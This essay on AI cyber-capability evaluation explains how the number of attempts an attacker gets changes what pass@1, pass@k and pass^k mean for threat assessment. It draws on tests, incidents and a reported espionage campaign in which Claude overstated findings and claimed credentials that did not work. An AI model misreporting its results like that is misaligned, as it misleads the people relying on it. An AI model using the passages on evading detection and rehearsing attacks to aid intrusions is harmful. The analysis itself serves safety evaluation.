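# Single-attempt accuracy and repeated attempts in assessing AI cyber threats

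## Attempts, success rates and threat scenarios

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations on new models, and developers use the results to help decide whether a model needs further safeguards. Evaluators usually give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice machine, let it try several times, and report the share of tries that worked, called the success rate. Judging a model's danger from its success rate also requires knowing how many tries an attacker would get.

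Suppose a model succeeds once in fifty tries at each of two tasks. The first is to find a flaw in a program that the attacker has copied to their own computer. Nobody is watching, so the attacker can restart the model whenever it fails, and a thousand failures use only computing time. The second is to act inside a company's network while security staff look out for intruders. A single clumsy step there may set off an alarm, after which the staff can remove the intruder and close the way in. A success rate of one in fifty is therefore plenty for the first task but close to useless for the second.

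Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, makes a similar distinction in *When Success Rates Mislead* between attackers who can go after many targets and attackers who want one particular live system. The first group can retry without much consequence and get by on an occasional success. An attacker in the second group, often a state or a group aligned with one, may find that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, closes that path permanently or brings legal and political trouble. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call a target "stateful" if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts and "non-stateful" if the attacker can reset or copy it.

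The per-attempt success rate that makes a model a threat in each case depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, what each one costs and what a failure reveals to defenders. It also depends on what the evaluators counted as an attempt.

### How a cyber evaluation runs

A language model only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a program around it, which evaluators call a scaffold or an agent harness. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task, runs the model's command on a test machine and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next command. Model and scaffold together make up an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together. The same model may therefore well have a different success rate in another scaffold.

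This exchange of commands and results continues until the model succeeds or reaches a limit set by the evaluator. These limits vary considerably. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gave the model up to 25 turns, while Irregular allowed 100 in one of its challenges and 1,000 in another. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, instead limits tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Its test of an Anthropic model, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), set limits ranging from 2.5 million tokens on the easier short tasks to 100 million on simulated network attacks.

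These limits affect the score, because an attempt that the scaffold cuts off at turn 25 counts as a failure even if the model would have succeeded by turn 40. Irregular objects that a score under a fixed cut-off reflects both the model's ability and an arbitrary limit, and would prefer to base the limit on what a relevant attacker could afford to spend. Irregular concedes that this still requires judgement, though the judgement would then be about attackers.

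An attempt, also called a "run" or "trial", is one complete try at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or the limit. Wei and colleagues distinguish attempts from the commands inside them by describing two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model issues commands and reads the results until it solves the task or uses up its rounds. The outer loop wipes the agent's memory of the failed try and restarts the task, until the agent succeeds or runs out of attempts. A model can therefore issue ten useless commands, notice its mistake and still succeed on its first attempt, and a higher limit on rounds gives it longer to recover in this way. A higher limit on attempts lets it start afresh more times.

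A test also needs a verifier, which Anthropic calls a grader, to determine whether an attempt succeeded. A good verifier checks the final state of the system, not the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The same problem occurs in cyber tests. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, the most common failure of one locally run model was declaring the attack complete before it had broken into all the services on the target.

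### Why the same attempt can end differently

An agent can succeed at a task, then fail when it starts again from an identical state. This happens largely because language models generate text by random sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run should be the same.

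In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not make runs identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, and runs at temperature 0 still diverged. Part of the cause is that computers round numbers, and the rounding can change with how the hardware divides up the work and what other requests it is handling. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in rounding can change which one the model picks. The test environment may also add variation, for instance when a tool takes longer to respond on one run than on another.

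A difference of one token can change the outcome because each later token depends on all the earlier ones. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The "search" run then looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the "check" run searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

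Those tasks were repairs rather than attacks, but the variation comes from how models generate text, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't affect cyber tasks too. The effect may be greater in long attacks, since Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with task length, though they leave testing this to later work.

Some failures are unrelated to the model's skill. The logs of 100 Claude runs in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* contained 91 error messages from an overloaded service, and the response times suggest that those requests never reached the model. Anyone who counted only successes would have attributed such failures to the model, but a real attacker would have tried again later.

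Because of all this variation, a single attempt is weak evidence. Evaluators therefore repeat the task and use the share of successful attempts to estimate p, the probability that any one attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 20%. This estimate applies only to the task, scaffold and limits tested.

### Tasks, ranges and threat scenarios

The standard cyber task is the capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, which evaluators adopted from competitions for human hackers. The evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, where the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness in the system. In the version Anthropic describes, the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that the flag is on another machine in the network. Submitting the right string proves success, so the verifier does little more than compare two strings.

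The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that a CTF gives the model a precise target, while a real attacker works under much vaguer conditions. It adds that a model may have seen published solutions to some challenges during training. CTFs also test skills one at a time, but Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* points out that real operations chain many different tasks together.

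A cyber range is a simulated network meant to test whether a model can carry an attack through a chain of many steps. The AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones", in which an attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Evaluators can report how far each attempt got as well as whether it finished. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also sets multi-stage tasks, and it assesses whether the model keeps to given constraints and recovers when the system is not in the state it expected.

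The ranges that the AI Security Institute used to test Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered security alerts. An attempt that real staff would have stopped halfway could still count as a success. For counting attempts, such a range is therefore closer to the copied program than to the monitored network, even if its machines are realistic.

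Unlike a test, a threat scenario describes who attacks what, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers write such scenarios in detail, naming the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. That list has no separate entry for the number of attempts, but it should, because two scenarios can match on every listed item and still require very different success rates.

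A measured p is good evidence for a threat scenario only to the extent that the test and the scenario share a domain. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* distinguishes a capability, the ability to apply know-how to reach some goal, from a domain, the environment where someone applies it. For example, reconnaissance from outside a target is quite different work from reconnaissance by an intruder who already has a foothold inside.

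### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators use three standard measures of success over repeated attempts. The per-attempt success rate, p, is called pass@1. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k".

If a model with p = 0.5 makes three independent attempts, there are eight equally likely sequences of successes and failures. Seven of them include at least one success, and one is all successes.

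| Measure | Meaning | Value at p = 0.5, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single attempt succeeds | 50% |
| pass@k | at least one of the three succeeds | 87.5% |
| pass^k | all three succeed | 12.5% |

The same model can thus score 87.5% or 12.5%, depending on the metric. Researchers first used pass@k for models that write code, where automatic tests can find a working program among many failures. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k because a service agent has to succeed with every customer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a model can produce some solutions, but not consistently.

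For the attacker with the copied program, the relevant measure is pass@k with a large k. For the attacker on the monitored network, who gets only one chance, it is usually pass@1, the probability that a single attempt works. The stricter pass^k applies when an attacker has to succeed several times in a row, for example against several organisations that would warn each other after the first failure.

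*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual way of estimating pass@k and pass^k is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Evaluators can guarantee this in a laboratory by resetting the machines between attempts. A live network is no longer the same target once its staff have seen an intruder, so a laboratory pass@10 is not the chance of breaking into it within ten tries.

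An average success rate also doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. The AI Security Institute most often reports the fraction of attempts that succeeded across a whole set of tasks, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. An average of 50% can come from a model that solves every task half the time, or from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With three attempts per task, the first model would solve 87.5% of tasks on average, while the second would still solve 50%.

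### Success rates and comparisons with experts

All these measures state performance as an objective success rate, the share of attempts that worked under stated limits. Performance can instead be compared with that of skilled humans. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) does this with a time horizon, the length of task, in experts' working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 80%. Other comparisons use an expert baseline, the measured performance of specialists on the same task. A success rate alone is simple to measure, but an outsider can't tell from a 30% rate on an unfamiliar task how hard the task was. Comparison with experts gives a more familiar scale, but an inexact one, because the tasks that are hard for humans are not always the ones that are hard for models. The number of attempts still matters, because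 a time horizon depends on the chosen success rate. An 80% horizon leaves out longer tasks that a model completes one time in fifty, and the attacker with the copied program could still use the model for those.

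## What decides how many attempts an attacker gets

An attacker working on a copy of a program can restart a model at will, while an intruder in a monitored network may get only one chance. The two cases differ in several ways that don't always occur together. For example, an attacker may be able to retry all day but unable to tell which attempt worked, or may have thousands of possible victims but only one chance at each.

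### Whether the attacker can reset or copy the target

Stateful environments keep the effects of earlier attempts. Wei and colleagues give the examples of a login page that locks an account after several failures and a website that blocks an attacker's internet address after detecting an attempt to slip commands into its database. Their non-stateful examples are analysing a program on the attacker's own machine and guessing passwords from their hashes. A hash is the scrambled form in which a system stores a password, and anyone with a copy of it can check guesses without contacting the system.

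Wei and colleagues simplify the two cases to extremes. In a non-stateful environment, the number of attempts, k, can be as large as the attacker's budget allows, while in a stateful one they set it to 1. But an account that locks after five wrong passwords allows five guesses, and a company that rarely reads its security logs may allow many more. An assessor who assumed k = 1 for such a company would underestimate the risk.

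The same technique can be used in both stateful and non-stateful environments. Wei and colleagues classify the login page with lockouts as stateful, but one of their non-stateful examples is an agent imitating QakBot, malware that guesses passwords for network services. Both cases involve guessing passwords on a live system, so the classification makes sense only if the services in the QakBot example don't lock accounts, or if the attacker has plenty of similar services to choose from.

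Statefulness also matters within a single attempt, because the agent can't return to an earlier state after a mistake. A useless command that is harmless in a laboratory might lock the account on a live system. A test without such consequences can therefore overstate both p and the number of attempts available.

### Whether the attacker can tell that an attempt succeeded

Repeated attempts are of little use to an attacker who can't tell which one worked. Wei and colleagues argue that this is rarely a problem in cybersecurity. An attacker who breaks in gains access, and one who breaks a code can read the message. Wei and colleagues first write that strong verifiers, or reliable ways to check whether an attempt worked, are common in many areas of cybersecurity. They later make the stronger claim that cyber tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers".

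Exploit development fits their description well. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that wrote more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. No human had to judge whether an exploit worked, because automatic checks looked for effects that QuickJS can't produce in normal use, such as a network connection.

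Such a check depends on being able to run the program. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes how people in 2025 would ask a chatbot to find flaws in a file and write a report. Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, received a flood of unvalidated reports. Results improved once agents could test their ideas and learn from the outcome.

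The claim of perfect verifiers is harder to defend for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) test this skill on 262 program files that they compiled from 19 programs of their own. Each file comes with six tasks, such as decoding archives in an unknown format or undoing the effects of a harmless imitation of malware without damaging the user's data. A private grader scores the answers, and the agents get no feedback on their scores while they work.

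The paper dates from August 2026. A revision that cites web pages accessed on 24 September gives results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off and no budget limit. A file counted as solved only if all six tasks passed. On that basis, the model's pass@1 was 88.0% and its pass@4 was 99.2%, so at least one of four answers was correct for almost every file, but only the grader could identify which.

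The gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on that grader. The model made four attempts at each of 262 files, and 126 of the 1,048 attempts fell short of full credit. For 69 files, it had both successes and failures. It follows that the model solved 191 files on all four attempts and two files on none. Someone who picked one of the four answers for each file at random would be right 88.0% of the time, the same rate as with a single attempt. Gaining the additional 11 or so percentage points requires a way of choosing the right answer, and Spence and colleagues didn't test one.

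A real attacker might do better than a random pick. If a decoder turns an unknown archive into readable files, it probably works. Checking that every effect of a piece of malware has been removed is much harder, though that is a defender's job. So the benchmark shows that "inherently perfect" is too strong, but not that reverse engineering lacks verifiers. Wei and colleagues give analysing a program on one's own machine as an example of a non-stateful environment, so an attacker can have unlimited retries without a reliable check.

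Checking results is even harder in a live operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state and that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The obvious way to check a password is to log in with it, but defenders can record the login, so checking carries some of the same risk as another attempt.

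### What a failure gives away

When an attack fails on someone else's copy of a program, the program's owner learns nothing. When it fails on a live system, the attacker may lose very little or everything. A lockout blocks access to one account, perhaps only for an hour. An alert can lead to the attacker losing all the access they have gained, and Heelan notes that it may expose the entire operation. If investigators identify the flaw and the software's maker fixes it, the attacker can no longer use it against any organisation that installs the fix.

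Repeated failures can also alert defenders, even if each one would go unnoticed on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports pass@12 for capture-the-flag tasks, which counts a task as solved even if eleven of twelve attempts fail, but pass@1 for CVE-Bench, where the model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI explains that consistency affects the cost of finding flaws and whether a model could evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

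Attackers differ in how much they mind exposure. Irregular points out that attacks are hard to attribute and that some attackers may care little about being publicly accused. A criminal beyond the reach of the police may not mind being named, while a government might call off an operation rather than risk a diplomatic crisis. Two attackers with the same model and target can therefore get different numbers of attempts.

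Besides the target's staff, the model's developer may notice an attack. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic detected the misuse because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts involved and notified affected organisations. An attacker who uses a model through its developer's service can therefore lose access before any victim has raised an alarm. This could happen even to the attacker with the copied program, unless the model runs on the attacker's own computers.

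### How many other targets would do

An attacker who needs to get into one particular target, like a burglar after a particular painting, can't switch to another after a failure. An attacker who will accept any of many targets loses only one of them by failing, so the number of possible targets can matter more than the number of attempts at each.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign of this kind. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries. The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods, but moved on to softer targets when defences were strong, so the campaign could work even if most attempts failed. AWS counts only the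 devices the attacker got into, so its figures don't give a success rate.

Irregular lists four features of scenarios that tolerate failure:

- The attacker can go after many systems at once.
- The attacker can try the same system repeatedly, since a failed cyberattack, unlike a failed burglary, can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open.
- Failure has limited consequences for the attacker.
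- Defenders have to find the real threats among failed attempts and ordinary traffic, and thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack.

A scenario need not have all four. The FortiGate attacker clearly had the first, and could do without repeated attempts at any one device.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that attackers will generate more alerts than human analysts can work through. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's point that large numbers of attempts are easier to detect, but both effects are plausible. Automatic defences may easily recognise a burst of failed attempts, while an overworked analyst may miss the one alert that matters. Which effect is stronger depends on how the defender handles alerts, and Irregular does not measure the effect it describes.

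The number of worthwhile targets also grows as attacks get cheaper. Irregular gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion today because the experts have more valuable targets. It calls this protection "attacker scarcity". If AI makes skilled work cheap, attackers can afford to attack such companies too.

When an attacker, often a state-backed group, wants to get into one particular live system, Irregular suggests asking how sensitive the target is, how much exposure the attacker can tolerate, what part humans play and how many attempts the attacker can realistically make before being detected. A very high chance of success within a few attempts may then matter more than cost. But state-backed groups don't necessarily fit this description. The group that Anthropic investigated targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful,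 which looks more like a campaign that could tolerate failures.

### How long the opening lasts

Every attack relies on an opening, such as an unfixed flaw or a working password, and the attacker's speed limits how many attempts are possible before it closes. In Heelan's experiments, the agents solved most of the challenges in under an hour, and he sometimes ran four agents in parallel. At one hour per attempt, with four running at once, an attacker working on a copy of the target could make 96 attempts in a day and 672 in a week. This calculation doesn't apply to a live network, where parallel attempts would disturb the same target and one alarm might end them all.

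An opening can close even when no attempt has failed, because the software's maker fixes the flaw or an employee changes a password. The FortiGate attacker's notes listed services that the owners had already patched and network ports that they had closed. This also affects attempts on a copy, because an exploit loses its value once the real targets stop running the version the attacker copied.

Across many targets, though, an opening can last a long time. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, finds that attackers who target the internet at large do best by updating their methods slowly and choosing flaws that are easy to exploit. This works only if enough systems remain unfixed. The paper's explanation is that these attackers put off the work of preparing a new attack until they expect it to pay better than the old ones. If AI reduces that work,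 they may switch to new flaws sooner, when fewer organisations have installed the fix.

Most cyber tests don't model an opening that closes while the attacker is still trying. Spence and colleagues stopped their runs of publicly available models after six hours, but that was a limit on testing and doesn't represent a defender who is about to install a fix.

### Five scenarios compared

The table applies these conditions to typical versions of five scenarios. The entries are judgements, and a particular target may differ.

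| Scenario | Reset or copy? | Success easy to recognise? | What a failure gives away | Would other targets do? | Opening | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline vulnerability research | Yes | Usually, if the program can run | Nothing to the target's owner | Often | Until someone fixes the flaw | As many as the attacker can afford |
| Opportunistic attacks on many organisations | No, but many targets are alike | Usually | Little | Yes | Long across all targets, often short at each | Few per target, many in total |
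| Guessing passwords where accounts lock | No | Yes | A lockout, perhaps an alert | Only if any account will do | Until the lockout | A handful per account |
| Targeted intrusion into a monitored network | Only in part | Partly; some results need checking on the live system | Possibly the whole operation | No | Until detection | One or very few |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure with one opening | Only in part | Yes, but perhaps too late to correct a mistake | The opening, perhaps the attacker's identity | Rarely | Short or unknown | One |

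In the password row, success is as easy to recognise as it could be, but this hardly helps the attacker because the account locks before they can take advantage of it. In opportunistic attacks, each target may be as stateful as the monitored network. The attacker gets many attempts only by treating one organisation as a substitute for another.

The Triton case, which predates AI agents, illustrates the infrastructure row. The US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over Triton, malware meant to disable a refinery's safety systems. According to the indictment, the malware instead caused a fault when he deployed it, and the safety systems shut the refinery down twice. TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* connects the charges to a 2017 incident at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack failed after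 the shutdowns, and the security company FireEye linked the malware to Russia in 2018.

The attackers had got into a very well-protected system, but a single fault still ended the attack. The Justice Department alleges that between February and July 2018 they went on to research similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. "One opening" therefore means one opening at a given target, and an assessor should still ask whether the attacker would settle for another target.

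### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker can have unlimited attempts at one stage of an operation and only one at another. For example, they might spend weeks developing an exploit on a copy of a program and then use it once on a live network. Wei and colleagues expect attackers to work this way in stateful environments, improving an agent as much as possible on practice material before making a single attempt on the real target.

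According to Heelan, an agent can develop an exploit offline and then use the finished solution. But getting into a network, moving through it, keeping access and taking data all require at least some searching on the real system, where one wrong action can end the search for good. He cautions that his experiments provide less evidence about these live stages. He suggests watching for companies that successfully sell agents to run other firms' production systems. This is a legitimate job with a similar constraint, since the agent can't experiment freely when it may delete a database that the business depends on.

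The espionage campaign had a similar division, although all of it took place on live systems. Claude did most of the early exploration by itself, but human operators had to approve the move to active exploitation and the use of stolen login details. The attackers kept human judgement for the steps where a mistake would harm them most.

The more closely a copy matches the real target, the more an attacker can rehearse on the copy instead of making attempts on the target. For a flaw in a standard product, the match can be nearly exact. If the target runs the same version with the same settings, an exploit that works reliably on the copy will probably work on the target too, even if it failed hundreds of times during rehearsal. Heelan's results suggest that such preparation is realistic for small programs, but he points out that the JavaScript software in Chrome or Firefox is at least ten times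 more complex than QuickJS.

A company's network is much harder to copy. OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber range lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. The range also has less clutter than a network people have used for years, which makes the best route easier for a model to find. The people defending a network are harder still to reproduce. An attacker can install the same security software as the target, but can't know whether the analyst on duty will investigate a particular alert.

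More rehearsal doesn't correct errors in the attacker's copy of the target. Suppose an attacker practises until the attack works every time on the copy, but there is only a 60% chance that the copy matches the target in every respect that matters. If the attack fails whenever the copy is wrong, its chance of success on the real target is 60%, however many more times the attacker rehearses.

An agent that can adapt may do better than this, since it could notice the difference and change its approach. AWS found that the FortiGate attacker got technically accurate plans from AI services but struggled when conditions differed from those plans. That attacker was a person of limited skill following a model's instructions, so the case is weak evidence of how well a strong model acting by itself would adapt. Tests that put the model in a system in an unexpected state, such as Irregular's CyScenarioBench,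 are better evidence of that than a high score on a familiar copy.

When an attack has both offline and live phases, a single success rate can understate or overstate the danger. Suppose a model completes a whole simulated attack in one of fifty runs. If nearly all the failures occurred while it was developing the exploit, a real attacker could have kept trying in private until the exploit worked, so the 2% greatly understates the danger. If they occurred after the model had entered the network, each might have ended a real operation. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to record where each run failed and measure the phases separately, using pass@k for work the attacker can do offline and pass@1 for the live part.

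## How repeated attempts raise the chance of one success

An attacker who can restart a model freely, for example while working on a copied program, needs only one of their attempts to succeed. The chance of at least one success can be high even if the model fails nearly every time. It depends on the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts and whether the attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

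### From one attempt to many

The simplest case is a single task where every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the probability of at least one success, P, is:

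P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For one task, pass@k is the chance P of at least one success in k attempts. If a model's success rate p on a single attempt is 0.02, its chance of failing fifty times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so P is about 64%. Fifty attempts produce one success on average but don't guarantee one. P reaches 87% after 100 attempts and passes 90% at the 114th. After 500 attempts, the chance of no success is about 1 in 24,000.

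Each attempt adds less to P than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones have failed. In this example, the first attempt adds 2 percentage points, the 50th adds 0.7 and the 100th adds 0.3.

### The success rate an attacker needs

An assessor may know roughly how many attempts a threat scenario allows and want to know what success rate would make a model dangerous in it. Rearranging the formula gives the answer:

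p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

The table shows the required p for three values of P.

| Attempts | For a 50% chance of one success | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 21% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.46% |

When the number of attempts, k, is large, a 90% chance of at least one success requires a success rate per attempt of about 2.3/k, so ten times as many attempts need only a tenth of the success rate. With 100 attempts, raising the chance from 90% to 99% requires a model that is about twice as reliable, or the same model and twice as many attempts.

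The model in the bottom row, with p = 0.23%, would probably succeed at least once for an attacker with 1,000 attempts, but an evaluator would see no success in about 98 out of 100 ten-attempt tests. Ten failures in a row are good evidence that a model is unreliable, but an evaluator can infer very little from them about whether it would succeed once in a thousand tries.

### Estimating pass@k from test runs

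Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to make 100 attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success. But the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each problem and calculated what share of all possible sets of 100 attempts would contain a success. For c successes in n runs, the estimate for one task is:

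pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of the estimates for all its tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs. Of these, 56 contain only failed runs, and the other 196 include at least one success. The estimate is 196/252, or 77.8%.

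Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%. Chen and colleagues show that this method gives too low a figure on average. In effect, it draws the five runs from the ten with replacement, so the same failed run can count more than once.

An example with two runs shows the problem. If p is 50%, the true pass@2 is 75%. An evaluator who runs the task twice will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut turns these results into estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5%. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%. They prove that the formula is right on average for any p, as long as n is at least k.

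The shortcut's error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so a laboratory that ran more tests would report a higher pass@k for the same model. According to Chen and colleagues, some error remains even with more than five times as many runs as k. Their formula avoids this bias, but any single estimate can still be far off, and it can't estimate pass@100 from ten runs. If none of the runs succeeded, the estimate is zero for every k up to the number of runs, even if the model would have succeeded on the next try.

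### When some tasks are harder than others

The first formula applies to a single task, but evaluators usually publish an average success rate over many tasks. With ten attempts per task, an average of 50% rises to 99.9% if the model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt, but stays at 50% if the model always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest.

Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. Suppose a model's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average is still 50%, but the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave about 9% of tasks unsolved, compared with 0.1% if all tasks were equally hard. Cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many attempts, whereas three or four more attempts would cut the chance of failing a single task with p = 50% to a tenth.

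Using a benchmark's average success rate in the formula therefore overestimates pass@k whenever difficulty varies. This error is the opposite of the one caused by using the observed rate for a single task, and it can be much larger. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try to fix real software problems up to 250 times each. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed per attempt, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them, and 250 practically all.

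Models fail some tasks no matter how many times they try. In the same study, all eight models in the small Pythia family failed every problem in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. If p is zero, the chance of at least one success is also zero, however many attempts the model makes. These models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to new ones.

Brown and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved within k attempts often follows a curve close to exp(a·k^(−b)), with a negative and b positive. The curve starts at pass@1 when k = 1 and climbs towards 100%, slowly if b is small. They fitted such curves to most of their results, though some results didn't follow them closely. As an illustration, the curve that passes through 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250 has a = −1.84 and b = 0.21. It gives 32% at 10 attempts and 50% at 100, so the first nine extra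 attempts add about 16 percentage points and the next 90 add about 17.

On any single task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each attempt, yet the average chance of at least one success across tasks climbs slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the tasks with very low success rates. The model soon solves the easy tasks, and after that the average rises only as fast as the model solves the hard ones, some of which may need thousands of attempts. The paper proves that b depends on how the success rates are distributed near zero. The more tasks there are with a tiny but positive p, the smaller b is.

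This makes it hard to predict the effect of many attempts from a few runs. With ten runs per task, a success rate of 1% usually looks the same as one of 0.01%, but with 1,000 attempts, only the first task is almost certain to be solved at least once. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to the measured success rates and using it to simulate results for larger values of k. On artificial data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. It is promising for evaluators who can't do thousands of runs, but it assumes a shape for the distribution where there is the least data.

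### How much recent models gain from retries

Results from late 2026 show how far real gains from retries fall short of the simple formula. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 250 open-source programs with planted security flaws. The models had to find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they were, and each made four attempts of up to an hour per program. These tasks are defensive, so the scores show what retries add on security work but don't measure success at attacking.

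The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The "equal difficulty" column is what the simple formula would predict if every task had the model's average success rate.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 if equal difficulty | Tasks passed on all four attempts | On one to three | On none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
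| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 96.8% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

GPT-6 Astra passed more tasks on all four attempts than any other model, but few of its tasks had mixed results, so retries raised its success rate by only 8.6 percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far less consistent and gained 16 points, which moved it from clearly behind GPT-6 Astra with one attempt to slightly ahead with four. If the same thing happened on attack tasks, which of two models is more dangerous could depend on how many attempts the attacker had.

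The gain also depends on the kind of task. In the reverse-engineering test by Spence and colleagues, four attempts cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 12% to 0.8%. In the repair test, the same number of attempts cut them only from 36% to 27%. An assessor therefore can't use the gain measured on one kind of task to estimate the gain on another.

### Failures with a common cause

Attempts can also fail together because of something they all share. Suppose a model's approach works half the time against one version of a program and never against another. If the two versions are equally common and the attacker doesn't know which one the target runs, a single attempt has a 25% chance of success. For ten attempts, the simple formula gives 94%, but the true figure is just under 50%, because at least one of the ten will almost certainly succeed if the target runs the first version, and none can if it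 runs the second.

A test by government institutes from several countries found some failures that a retry could overcome and others with a shared cause. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two openly released models made ten attempts at each of 79 capture-the-flag tasks from the InterCode collection. One model had both successes and failures on 45 tasks (57%), and the other on 39 (49%). A single run could therefore have ended in either success or failure on roughly half the tasks. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

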